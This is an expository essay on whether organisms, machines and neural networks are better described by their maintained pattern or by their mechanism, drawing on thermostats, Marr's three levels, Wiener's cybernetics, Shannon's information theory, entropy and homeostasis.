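# Describing organisms and automata by their pattern or by their mechanism

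## Describing a system by its parts or by its organisation

There are two common ways to describe a living thing, a machine or a computer program. A mechanistic description lists the parts and how they act on one another. A pattern-level description gives the organisation that the system maintains, without specifying what it is made of. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued for describing organisms at the pattern level, reasoning that an organism is a pattern that lasts while its material comes and goes. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about how far pattern-level description can go.

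A household thermostat can be described by its parts or by its pattern. An older one contains a strip of two metals bonded together, typically brass and steel. According to Nave's *Bimetallic Strips*, brass expands by about 19 parts per million per degree Celsius and steel by about 13, so the layers of a ten-centimetre strip come to differ in length by 0.6 micrometres per degree. The layers cannot slide past each other, so the strip bends. When the room cools, the brass shrinks more and the strip curls towards the brass side. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip* describes an arrangement in which the strip then touches a contact, or tilts a small mercury switch, and closes the circuit that runs the furnace. Once the room is warm again, the strip pulls away and the furnace stops. All of this describes the thermostat by its parts, whereas a description of its pattern needs only the fact that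 it keeps the room near 20 degrees.

The one-line description is enough to predict that the furnace will run longer if a window opens in January, and that the room will settle near 22 if a visitor turns the dial to 22. Predicting faults, or how far the temperature swings on either side of 20, requires knowing about the strip and the parts around it. A dirty contact, for example, will leave the house cold. If the furnace circuit opened only when the room reached the set temperature, the room would tend to get too warm, so the thermostat that UC Santa Barbara describes has a short wire, the anticipator, which gently warms the strip while the furnace runs and makes it open the circuit a little early. The reference publisher EBSCO says a common mistake is to install a thermostat next to a heat register. The strip responds to the air that touches it, so the hot air turns the furnace off while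 the rest of the room is still cold. The one-line description is false in that house, and one has to look at the strip to see why.

The mechanistic description is also incomplete, because describing how a thermostat's brass and steel strip bends leaves out the room. To explain why the room stays at 20 degrees, one has to add the furnace, the heat lost through the walls and the dial setting, and the explanation then applies only to that installation.

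If an electronic sensor and a chip replace the strip, every statement about brass and steel becomes false, but the statement about 20 degrees stays true. The heat-register fault also remains, because the new sensor still reads only the air around it. Whatever its materials, the device measures temperature at one spot and acts on a whole room. The engineering society IEEE describes thermostats at this intermediate level, as negative-feedback controllers that open or close a circuit to correct the temperature when it strays from the set point by more than a certain margin, called the dead band. This description leaves the materials open but still lets one predict a failure. Arguably, much of the dispute over pattern-level description is about intermediate descriptions like this one rather than one-line summaries.

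Feedback also makes the summary "about 20 degrees" as reliable as it is. Wiener defined feedback as controlling a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance. His example was a gun that turns to follow a target. The gun moves easily when its grease is warm but lags when the grease is frozen or full of sand. Engineers therefore add an element that measures the lag and pushes the gun harder to correct it, which makes the gun's performance depend much less on the grease. If the push is too hard, the gun overshoots, comes back, and may keep swinging more and more widely. Feedback thus makes the behaviour fairly independent of the components, but only within limits that depend on the components.

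### Terms

A *system* is any set of things that someone chooses to treat together, with everything else counted as surroundings. The strip and its contact make a system, and so do the strip, the furnace and the room. The *state* of a system is the set of values its variables have at a given moment, such as a temperature of 19.2 degrees with the circuit closed. A *component* is a part with states of its own. From here on, a *pattern* means an organisation that can stay the same while its material or components change.

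An *automaton* is a device, physical or abstract, whose present state and input determine its next state and its output. Wiener used the word more broadly, applying it to the figures that dance on a music box. He contrasted these figures, which follow a preset course and sense nothing outside themselves, with a kitten that looks up when somebody calls it. The automatic machines of his day, with photoelectric cells and thermocouples as sense organs, were like the kitten in this respect. The strict definition covers them too, and it fits the thermostat well. Suppose that the dead band runs from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees and that the automaton has two states, on and off. Below 19.5 the next state is on, above 20.5 it is off, and in between the state stays as it was. At 20 degrees, then, the temperature alone does not determine whether the furnace is running, and one also has to know the present state.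 Something physical has to store that state, but the rule does not specify what.

A *level of description* is a choice of variables, and finer levels distinguish more states. A list of the positions of all the atoms in the strip would distinguish a vast number of states that are all "on" in the two-state automaton.

### Four things that people call levels

That last definition is stricter than common usage. People use "level" to mean at least four different things, and even specialists confuse them. On the first page of *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) correct other contributors to the same journal issue on this point.

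The word "level" sometimes refers to size. In this sense, a crystal grain in the metal strip and a grain of soot in the furnace are on the same level, and the room is on a higher one. Sometimes it refers to part and whole, so that a system is one level above its parts, and what the system does is one level above what the parts do. The strip is then one level below the thermostat, and the thermostat is one level below the heating system. The soot, however small, is not below the thermostat in this sense because it is not part of the thermostat.

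"Level" can also mean degree of abstraction, or what LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* calls a "level of abstractness". Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from cell biology in which two points, X and Y, are joined by an arrow each way to show that each inhibits the other. The drawing does not specify what X and Y are. The biologist John Tyson and his collaborators repeatedly found this arrangement in the networks by which cells regulate their genes. They used computer models to show that, over a broad range of parameter values, it can work as a switch that needs a high input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped well below that. A thermostat with a dead band has the same sort of gap between turning on and turning off. Going from particular genes to "X inhibits Y, and Y inhibits X" means describing the same thing in less detail, not moving from a part to a whole.

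The fourth sense, now the standard one in cognitive science, comes from the vision researcher David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, he argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level, at the top, describes what the device computes and why. The register adds, and Marr explained why using rules that shoppers find fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. Marr wrote that these rules define addition, as a theorem, so a register that multiplied the prices would be the wrong machine for a shop however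 well it ran.

The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register might hold its numbers in decimal digits, add the units first, and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Binary digits would need somewhat different rules, and Roman numerals would make addition much harder. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm that the register's transistors carry out, and Marr reported that two programmers had used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses without losing.

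Bechtel and Shagrir argue that the "why" is the distinctive part of the top level, because answering it requires the investigator to look outside the device. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals for how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals for where the eye should be. The cells integrate, rather than multiply or factorise, because the position of a moving eye is the integral of its velocity. The operation inside the brain therefore matches a relation between the quantities it has to control, which could not be discovered from details of the cells alone.

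Before Marr settled on three levels, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, distinguished four, splitting the lowest of the later three in two. Poggio later recalled that they had started from work on the fly's visual system, which put behaviour at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters for comparing pattern and mechanism because an outside observer can record what an animal does, but the record alone does not show why that is the right thing to do.

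The computational and algorithmic levels both leave the hardware unspecified, so both count as pattern-level descriptions. Whether a description still holds after a part is replaced depends on how much it covers. A chip that copies the thermostat's old on-off rule differs from the strip only in hardware. But IEEE also lists controllers that follow other strategies, such as proportional ones, which vary the correction with the size of the error and overshoot less. Replacing the strip with one of these changes the algorithm as well as the hardware, though "keeps the room near 20 degrees" still holds.

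Marr thought that the three levels were only loosely connected and that some phenomena could be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is explained mostly by the physical machinery of vision. The Necker cube is a line drawing that viewers see as a solid in two alternating ways. A brain network with two stable states is presumably involved, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the drawing's two plausible three-dimensional interpretations. Still, Marr did not think the lower levels could be ignored. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for each particle, but must still show that the two descriptions are consistent in principle. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation want more than consistency. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,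 they object that Marr's levels are different simplifications of a single mechanistic model, rather than independent layers of explanation, and should therefore fit together.

### Wiener and cybernetics

Marr wrote a generation after Wiener, who had come to similar questions from engineering. Wiener was born in Columbia, Missouri, in 1894, took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of prediction for anti-aircraft fire, in which the gun must be aimed at where the aircraft will be. After the war he turned to biological problems with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. He also refused further military work, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter refusing an aircraft company researcher's request for one of his wartime papers.

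Wiener coined the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman in the summer of 1947, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*. His book of that name came out in 1948 with the subtitle *Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. Cyberneticians studied how animals and machines steer themselves by means of messages, including messages about the results of their own actions. Their subjects ranged from thermostats and gun controls to the nervous system and the first electronic computers, and mathematicians and engineers met regularly with biologists, anthropologists and psychiatrists to discuss them. Wiener claimed that organisms and machines are alike in organisation, while conceding that their mechanisms differ. He wrote that both can hold back the general drift towards disorder, locally and for a while, but that he did not mean the physical and chemical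 processes of life are the same as those in a machine that imitates life.

*The Human Use of Human Beings* was Wiener's version for readers without the mathematics, and its 1950 and 1954 editions are rather different. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who introduced the 1989 reprint, compared them. The 1950 edition is more political. In it Wiener said he wanted to explain what machines might do in fields until then thought purely human, to warn against the selfish exploitation of those possibilities, and to protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" by organisations in which all orders come from above. In the last pages he attacks cold-war America along with the Communist Party and the Catholic Church. The 1954 edition omits most of the criticism of America, has a much shorter chapter on progress and entropy, and adds remarks on newer work such as that of the British cyberneticist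 Ross Ashby. Heims suspected that the publisher preferred a safer focus at the height of McCarthyism, though he thought Wiener must have agreed to the changes.

In the revision, Wiener also reorganised the book around the American physicist Willard Gibbs, a change that matters more here than the politics. Gibbs had considered all the worlds that fit the answers to a limited set of questions, rather than a single world. On this view, physics answers particular questions about the universe and no longer attempts a total account of it. A description can be correct and useful while leaving almost everything about the components undecided.

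### Neural networks, and the question

An artificial neural network is a long calculation carried out by simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result, called the unit's *activation*, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit the training data. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, like the metals and dimensions of the thermostat's strip, while the activations change with every input, like the strip's bend. A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an architecture that splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token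 into a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts these numbers according to the surrounding text, so that "bat" may lose its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Such a network contradicts the expectation that a system's parts are hidden and its behaviour is plain. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers understand the hardware, have the whole calculation written out as matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective. They still fail to predict much of what the finished model can do. A complete list of the parts, with billions of entries, is available from the first day, but it does not by itself explain the model. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) conclude that researchers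 should treat language models as a new and opaque kind of organism and study them largely through their ordinary inputs and outputs. They judge that this approach has led to more discoveries than inspecting the internals. They also regard the two kinds of study as complementary, which leaves open how to divide the work between them.

A tenant who wants to be warm needs to know only that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, but whoever repairs it needs to know about the strip. These needs are easy to tell apart for a thermostat, because anyone can take the cover off and swap the parts, but this is much harder for an animal or for a network that no one designed weight by weight. How can one tell whether a pattern-level description of such a system is enough or whether one needs the mechanism?

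## Wiener's measure of information: pattern against noise

In the first chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener treated messages as a form of pattern and organisation. He measured their information with a quantity adapted from entropy, which in physics measures how disorganised a set of possible states is. The information in a set of messages measures how organised the set is. Wiener thought the same quantity could measure how much pattern there is in machines and animals, which would help in deciding whether a pattern-level description is enough. For a single message, the information is the negative logarithm of the message's probability, so a less probable message gives more information. Wiener wrote that clichés are, for this reason, less illuminating than great poems.

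In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) started from the toss of a coin. Learning which of two equally probable alternatives happened gives one unit of information, which he called a decision and engineers now call a bit. Picking out one of eight equally probable alternatives takes three decisions, because each decision halves the number of alternatives left. The number of decisions is the negative of the base-2 logarithm of the probability, which is 3 for a probability of 1/8. Using logarithms also makes information additive, so two independent messages with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4, which carry 3 bits and 2 bits, have a joint probability of 1/32 and together carry 5 bits.

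Measurements follow the same rule. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 32 degrees. A thermometer that places it within a one-degree interval cuts the range to 1/32 and gives 5 bits, and one that places it within a half-degree interval gives 6. An exact reading would give infinitely many bits, but no instrument is exact, so Wiener counted only the binary digits that the instrument's error leaves significant. When some values are more probable than others, he replaced the interval with a probability curve f(x) and took the average of its logarithm, ∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, which is larger for a tall, narrow curve than for a low, wide one.

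Wiener warned that the amount of information would generally change if one replaced x with x³. Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to one metre, and somebody reports that the next cube has a side of less than half a metre. If all side lengths are equally probable, the report gives 1 bit of information. If all volumes are equally probable, the same report gives 3 bits, because it puts the volume below an eighth of a cubic metre. To tell which figure is right, one has to know how the machine chooses its cubes, since inspecting the cube will not show this.

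### The ensemble

The information in a message can be measured only after someone specifies which other messages could have arrived. If the possible letters are equally probable, receiving an A gives 1 bit when only A or B could have arrived, and about 4.7 bits when any of the 26 letters could have. Wiener pointed out that if only one message is possible, the most efficient way to send it is to send nothing. The set of possible messages or states, with their probabilities, is called the *ensemble*.

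Wiener took the idea from Gibbs, who developed it because no physical measurement is perfectly precise. An engineer who measures a machine knows only that its parts start somewhere within a range of positions and speeds, so Gibbs worked out what to expect across the whole range. In this scheme entropy belongs to a class of possible states, and Wiener was explicit that it does not belong to the outside world as such. His example is a bottle of gas with two halves. "So many particles on the left and so many on the right" describes a class that contains every arrangement with those numbers, and the entropy of the class is the logarithm of its probability. The numbers are nearly equal most of the time because that is by far the most probable condition. Wiener therefore pictured a universe that drifts from improbable, organised states towards a more probable sameness.

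An engineer usually has one recording rather than an ensemble of them. Gibbs faced a similar problem and assumed that a system left running long enough passes through every state compatible with its energy. Wiener considered this false for all but trivial systems. In *Cybernetics* he relied instead on theorems by the mathematicians George Birkhoff and John von Neumann. They show that, under certain conditions, the average over time within one record almost always equals the average over the ensemble, so one long recording of a telephone line can supply the statistics of all the signals it might have carried. A central condition is that those statistics stay the same over time. A telephone line may come close to meeting this condition for an hour, but an animal comes close only over short stretches because it grows, learns and ages, so the choice of ensemble is much more open.

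### Shannon's opposite sign

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published almost the same measure in 1948. If the possible messages have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, Shannon's H is the sum of −p log p over all of them. A fair coin gives 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time gives 0.88, because its tosses are easier to guess. Wiener's average has no minus sign, so his figure for the fair coin is −1.

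Both men would nevertheless agree that watching the coin land gives one bit. Wiener's figure rises from −1 to 0, and Shannon's uncertainty falls from 1 to 0. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, quotes a letter that Shannon wrote to Wiener about this in October 1948. Shannon explained that he measured the information produced by a choice from a set, so a larger set meant more information. Wiener, he wrote, took a larger set to mean more uncertainty and therefore less information. Shannon did not believe that the difference had "any real significance", and Wiener agreed with his explanation of it. But the French physicist Léon Brillouin rejected Wiener's reversal of the sign in 1951.

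Shannon was right that the sign hardly matters for calculation, but it matters more if "information" is also supposed to mean "organisation". Somebody who types at random on 27 keys, the letters and a space bar, produces about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon later put ordinary English at around 1 bit, because so much of it is predictable from the preceding text. In his sense, the random typist produces more information. Wiener wrote in the 1950 edition, as Kline notes, that a purely haphazard pattern can convey no information, and each position is consistent with its author's choice of sign. But Wiener also used the negative logarithm of a single message's probability, which creates a problem for his remark about poems. A great poem is less probable than a cliché, and a page of random typing is less probable than either, so by this measure the typing should be the most illuminating of the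 three.

Warren Weaver, who wrote a popular account of Shannon's theory, accepted this sort of consequence. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, he writes that information concerns what one could say more than what one does say, and that a message full of meaning can carry exactly as much information as pure nonsense.

Shannon could accept it too, because his number is useful whether or not one calls it organisation. It gives the smallest average number of binary digits needed to encode a source's messages. He also proved that, up to a fixed rate for each noisy channel, suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes. The chapter *Wiener* in the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play* describes this analysis of coding as the key element missing from Wiener's work. No theorem of that kind supports Wiener's number as a measure of organisation, so one has to test it on cases.

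### A hundred coin tosses

For these probabilities, a bottle with 100 gas particles is equivalent to 100 tosses of a fair coin, with heads for a particle in the left half and tails for one in the right. A run of 100 heads looks organised, and its probability is 2^-100, or less than one in 10^30. Any particular jumble of heads and tails has the same probability, so every exact sequence gives 100 bits. Improbability is therefore not enough to make a sequence organised.

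The difference is in how probable the classes are. Only two sequences have all their tosses alike, so that class has a probability of 2^-99, and learning that the tosses fell into it gives 99 bits. One more bit settles whether they were heads or tails. The class "45 to 55 heads" has a probability of about 0.73, so learning that the tosses fell into it gives only 0.46 of a bit, and identifying the exact sequence takes another 99.54 bits. The total is 100 bits in both cases. Wiener's information is the number of bits gained from learning the class, and Shannon's entropy is the number still needed to identify the sequence. On this reading, "organised" means belonging to a class that is improbable within the ensemble, which fits Wiener's treatment of the bottle.

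This only partly answers the objection, since anyone can make up an improbable class afterwards. If we take the jumble that actually came up and add the sequence with heads and tails swapped, that class also has two members and gives 99 bits. "All alike" seems different because someone could have named it in two words before the first toss, an idea that later writers developed into tests of pattern by compression. Whether the tosses are all alike is also a poor question to ask routinely, because the answer is almost always no and so gives practically no information on average. Asking whether there are 45 to 55 heads gives an average of 0.84 of a bit.

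### Crystals

A crystal is the physical counterpart of 100 heads. Its atoms repeat one arrangement, and its entropy is low. Yet most people would call a bacterium more organised than a grain of salt, and improbability does not obviously put them in that order. In the coin example, it ranks the counterpart of a crystal above a sentence. If every five tosses stand for one character, 100 tosses spell out 20 characters. If English carries 1 bit per character, about 2^20 of the possible sequences, roughly a million, would read as English. Learning that the tosses read as English would then give 80 bits, against 99 for learning that they are all alike. The true figure for English is probably lower than 80, because English is that predictable only over longer stretches.

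Crystals also form by themselves, so whether order is improbable must depend on the ensemble, the set of possible states being considered. A gram of water gives off about 334 joules as it freezes. At its freezing point, 273 degrees above absolute zero, this lowers its entropy by about 1.22 joules per degree. A freezer at 263 degrees that absorbs the same heat gains about 1.27 joules per degree, so the total entropy rises. The heat of freezing is slightly smaller at the lower temperature, but the total still rises. Ice is extremely improbable among all the arrangements that the water molecules could take, but it is the expected result among the states of the water and the cold freezer together.

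Wiener knew that some people doubted whether entropy and biological disorganisation are the same thing. He conceded in a footnote that he would have to evaluate their criticisms sooner or later. For the time being he assumed that the differences lay in the systems rather than in the quantities, but this assumption does not resolve the problem of the crystal.

Wiener came closer in a discussion of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell placed between two compartments of gas. The demon lets fast particles through one way and slow ones the other, so that one side heats up and the other cools, apparently without any work being done. Wiener argued that the demon can sort particles only if it receives information about them, which must reach it by some physical means, such as light. The random motion of its surroundings eventually affects the demon too,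 and it stops working, but this may take a long time. Wiener called the working period *metastable*, meaning that it lasts but is not the final state. He suggested that enzymes might be metastable demons and that living organisms, whose stable state is death, resemble them.

This does separate the bacterium from the salt. An ice cube in a freezer is already in its stable state, and a sealed bag will keep it there, whereas a bacterium needs a continuing supply of food. But the distinction depends on how each keeps its low entropy, not on how improbable it is, and it groups a candle flame with the bacterium. Heims's introduction to Wiener's book adds a complication from later physics, the argument by the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his co-workers that systems far from equilibrium can settle into stable, orderly patterns on their own, without anything like a demon. "Organised means improbable"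 is half a definition at best. An organised thing belongs to a class that is improbable in some stated ensemble, but so do many things that nobody would call organised.

### Separating a message from noise

Wiener had arrived at his measure through a practical problem that did not require him to define organisation. During the war, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow were designing devices to predict an aircraft's path from its past positions. The better a device followed smooth curves, the more easily a small irregularity sent it into oscillation. A less sensitive device coped better with rough curves. Wiener concluded that the best device depends on the statistics of the paths. He expressed the average squared error as a function of the device and used the calculus of variations to find the device that minimised it.

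Wiener used the same method to design filters, which estimate a message from a record of it mixed with noise. Given the statistics of both the message and the noise, the method finds the operation on the record whose output is closest, on average, to the original message. Like Wiener, Shannon worked on fire control for guns during the war. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shannon, Claude Elwood*, he and his colleagues saw an "obvious analogy" between smoothing out tracking errors and separating a signal from interference.

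A single temperature reading illustrates the principle. Suppose a room's temperature varies around 20 degrees with a variance (the average squared departure from the mean) of 3. The sensor adds an independent error with a variance of 1, and both follow a bell curve. Three quarters of the variance in the readings comes from the room, so if the sensor reads 22, the best estimate is three quarters of the way from 20 to 22, or 21.5. The remaining variance is 0.75, a quarter of the original 3. The standard deviation has therefore halved, so the reading has provided one bit of information.

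Wiener's general formula gives the same answer. If the message has variance a and the noise has variance b, the information about the message is half the logarithm of (a + b)/b. It grows without limit as the noise disappears and approaches zero as the noise grows. A filter for a signal that changes over time similarly keeps more of the frequencies at which the message is strong compared with the noise. A live filter can use only the signal received so far, so a short delay usually improves the result.

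Wiener also showed that no operation on a message can add information on average. Given the statistics, the filtered figure of 21.5 contains nothing about the room that was not already in the raw 22. A filter removes variation that its user does not want, and the calculation is the same whichever variation that is. A technician checking the sensor wants to know its error, so for her the room's real changes are the noise. With a and b swapped, the same reading gives her about 0.2 of a bit. Wiener later used random electrical noise, which telephone engineers try to remove, as a test signal for unknown circuits.

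So the line between pattern and noise depends on what someone wants to know, but the results are not a matter of taste. Given the variances and the bell curves, a tenant who claims to have learned two bits about the room from that one reading is wrong.

### Information that gets through

A filter's designer decides what counts as the message, but an animal in a wood has no designer to do this. Wiener wanted an account of meaning that would also cover the animal. His early attempt was crude. Kline reports that in the 1950 edition he equated the amount of information in a message with its amount of meaning. Shannon had declared meaning irrelevant to his own theory, and several philosophers and psychologists warned against reading meaning into either man's measure.

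Elsewhere Wiener had a better idea. He counted information as semantically significant when it reaches an "activating mechanism" in the system that receives it. Meaning then depends on the receiver as well as the message. He observed that an odour seems to make an ant behave in a highly standardised way, but that what the odour can convey depends on the whole nervous constitution of the ants that send and receive it.

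The thermostat is a simpler receiver. Daylight, voices and warm air all reach its case, but normally only warmth bends the strip enough to work the contact. On Wiener's account, the warmth is significant to the thermostat and the voices are not, however many bits they carry. The receiver's construction therefore determines which differences count, which the measure of information does not do.

Defining significant information as whatever reaches the activating mechanism does not capture everything people usually mean by meaning. Hot air from a nearby heat register reaches the thermostat's contact, so it qualifies as fully as the warmth of a properly heated room. Yet people would want to say that the hot air misleads the thermostat. That description assumes that the strip's bend is supposed to indicate the temperature of the whole room, which depends on what the thermostat is for. Marr's question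 of why a device computes what it does likewise required looking outside the device.

Wiener's account also makes meaning depend partly on the receiver's mechanism. The number of bits in a message depends on the ensemble of possible messages alone, whatever the receiver is made of. But to learn that voices mean nothing to a thermostat, one has to examine the strip inside it or test whether a voice turns on the furnace.

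## Describing an organism by the questions that reveal its organisation

In the fifth chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, "Organization as the Message", Wiener described the organism as a message. He called this idea a metaphor and warned that the chapter contained some fantasy. He wrote that organisms stand against chaos and death as messages stand against noise. To describe an organism, we "answer certain questions about it which reveal its pattern" rather than catalogue its molecules. Wiener took the metaphor seriously, and he agreed with the mathematician Jacob Bronowski that mathematics is also an enormous metaphor, which people should judge by its success. One way to judge the organism metaphor is by the conclusion he drew from it, that a person could in principle travel by telegraph.

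### The argument for the telegraph

The argument starts from metabolism. Food and air become flesh, and the material of the flesh later leaves the body as waste. Wiener reported that biologists who tagged chemical elements and followed them through the body had found that every component turned over much faster than anyone expected. "Every" is too strong, since tooth enamel and the core of the eye's lens keep much of their original material for life. But if people survive the replacement of even most of their material, that is enough to show that a person is not the same thing as a particular collection of atoms.

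According to Wiener, an organism persists as a pattern maintained by homeostasis, in which feedback keeps a variable within limits by opposing departures from them. His examples were body temperature, hormones, and the oxygen, carbon dioxide and salt in the blood. He called this pattern the touchstone of personal identity and compared people to whirlpools in a river. A whirlpool keeps its shape while water passes through it, but the current and the river bed maintain that shape, and the whirlpool cannot correct itself if they change. His other comparison, with a flame, is a little closer, because a flame's own heat keeps the fuel burning.

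A pattern is a message, and people already transmit patterns of sound and light by radio and television. Suppose a machine received the whole pattern of somebody's body and brain, including the memories, and rebuilt it in suitable matter. If homeostasis then kept the rebuilt body going, the person would have been transmitted. Wiener thought this was far from being achieved but not absurd in itself.

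The weakest step is the one from "not this material" to "the pattern alone". Metabolism replaces the body's material gradually while the body keeps working, whereas the telegraph would replace all of it at once, after an interruption. A few pages after the whirlpools, Wiener located biological individuality in "a certain continuity of process" and in the organism's memory of its past development, and an interruption would break that continuity. Yet fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, with their metabolism all but stopped, and some of those embryos have grown into healthy people. The process can apparently stop if the arrangement remains. But a frozen embryo also keeps its atoms, and nobody has seen an organism survive having its processes stopped and its material replaced at the same time.

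### Twins and divided machines

Wiener discussed how a pattern, unlike a stone, can be in two places. After the first division of a fertilised frog's egg, an experimenter can separate the two cells, and each will grow into a complete frog. Human identical twins arise in the same way, and some armadillos regularly bear identical quadruplets. An operator can also copy the instructions and records in one computing machine onto another, and the two will develop in parallel until their experiences differ. Wiener saw no inconsistency in a living individual dividing into two who share a past but then develop differently.

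Wiener thought that a mind might even divide without its body doing so. Morton Prince, a Harvard doctor, had described a girl who seemed to have several personalities, and Wiener suggested that her case might resemble a machine whose connections had split into partly independent assemblies. He admitted that psychiatrists at the time were sceptical about Prince's work. Individuals can also merge, as an egg and a sperm do, or as two machines do when an engineer couples them.

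Division poses a problem for telegraphing a person. If the sending office did not destroy the original, two people would have equally good claims to be the traveller, but they could not both be her, because they would not be the same person as each other. Wiener denied that mental identity exists in the absolute sense that the Church's idea of the soul requires. On his view, the pattern can show that somebody continues an earlier person, but not that only one person does. Biologists can easily accept this, since cells split and merge all the time, but it is less satisfactory for a traveller who wants to know whether she will wake up at the other end.

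### What a question is

Wiener did not define "question", but his account of Gibbs provides most of a definition. He wrote that entropy belongs to sets of possible worlds, and therefore to the answers to specific questions about the world. An answer therefore corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. Let S be the set of all states a system could be in. A question divides S into non-overlapping classes that together cover S, and the answer identifies the class that contains the actual state. The joint answer to several questions identifies the states that belong to all the chosen classes. A pattern is then a joint answer that stays the same while the state keeps changing.

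Body temperature is a simple example. Wiener gave the normal value as 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, or 37 Celsius. He said that a change of one degree Fahrenheit makes people take notice and that a change of ten will almost certainly kill them. People have survived much deeper cooling. These figures divide the possible states of a body into five classes: within one degree of normal, one to ten degrees above or below it, and more than ten degrees above or below it.

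The answer "within one degree of normal" fixes the average energy of the molecules' random motion to within about 0.2 per cent, because that energy is roughly proportional to the temperature above absolute zero, and normal body temperature is about 558 Fahrenheit degrees above it. Almost nothing else about the body affects the answer. It does not depend on which molecules are in the body, where they are, how fast any one of them is moving, or whether the warmth comes from shivering or from a blanket.

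A warm bath can have the same temperature as a living body, so temperature alone hardly reveals an organism. Adding questions about oxygen, carbon dioxide, salt and hormones narrows the class of states that fit the answers. This gives a fairly exact sense to Wiener's remark that the pattern becomes less probable as the organism becomes more fully an organism. A body that holds temperature and salt steady stays within a certain class of states. If it also holds eight other variables steady, it stays within a smaller part of that class, which must be less probable in the same ensemble.

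But readings taken at a single moment cannot show that a body *holds* its temperature. The bath will be cold in a few hours. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the temperature would recover if the room became colder. This is still a question in the sense just defined, because it divides present states according to what would follow from them. Answering it requires either cooling the room and waiting, or knowing how the body works. A bath with a heater and a thermostat would also pass this test.

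### Which questions count

There are 115,975 ways to divide ten states into classes, and a body has far more than ten states. Most of the possible questions are useless. "Does the left hand contain an odd number of molecules?" meets the definition of a question, but its answer changes all the time. The answer to "Does the body contain more than a thousand atoms?" is very stable, but a biologist learns nothing from it.

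Homeostasis seems to offer a way to choose which variables belong in a description of an organism without depending on anybody's interests. If a person becomes slightly too cold, she shivers and the blood vessels in her skin narrow, which brings her temperature back up. If somebody moves her chair a metre to the left, nothing in her body returns her to the old position. An experimenter can therefore discover which variables an organism regulates by disturbing them and seeing whether the organism restores them. On this view, temperature belongs in the description of a human being because the body controls it, whether or not a doctor cares about it.

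In *How Does a Molecule Become a Message?* (1969), the physicist Howard Pattee gave some support to the idea that living systems do their own sorting. He asked what distinguishes communication between molecules from the ordinary forces between them, and suggested that one necessary condition is that very complex interactions have a very simple result. Good traffic lights, for example, respond only to a small amount of information about when cars arrive and in which direction. An enzyme that works as a switch turns a huge variety of molecular motions into two outcomes, on and off. So the cell's own machinery divides states into classes, and did so long before there were biologists. Pattee added that a switch works only by losing detailed information about the motions of its particles. It will therefore sometimes be on when it should be off, so the cell's classes are slightly inexact.

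The biologists Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, gave the observer a larger role. In his introduction to the book, Humberto Maturana described an arrangement of four components in which A acts on B, which leads B to act on C, and this reduces the production of D. Somebody who looks at the whole arrangement may say that A controls the production of D, but each component interacts only with its neighbours, and A never acts on D directly. Maturana concluded that regulation, control and function are relations that an observer specifies by referring to the whole. Similarly, the molecules in a shivering muscle only push and pull on the molecules next to them, and only an observer who measures the temperature can say that they are regulating it.

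This is right about the word "control", but regulation is still a matter of fact. Someone has to decide to measure D, for whatever reason, but whether the production of D recovers after a disturbance does not depend on that person. Two observers who disagree about what the arrangement is for can run the same test and get the same result.

A more serious difficulty is that recovery from a disturbance is not enough to show regulation. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and few people would say that it regulates its position. Wiener wanted to count only recovery through negative feedback, and one usually has to look at the mechanism to establish that. He faced this problem himself in a dispute that the literary scholar Hayles (1999) recounts in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had tried to define purposeful behaviour without reference to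 internal structure. The philosopher Richard Taylor replied that their definition either covered any behaviour or attributed an observer's purposes to the machine. His examples included a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a submarine that follows a boat because a cable joins them. Wiener and Rosenblueth answered that neither of these uses negative feedback. As Hayles points out, they could say so only by discussing what was inside, so in this case, at least, they needed the mechanism to decide which pattern-level description was correct.

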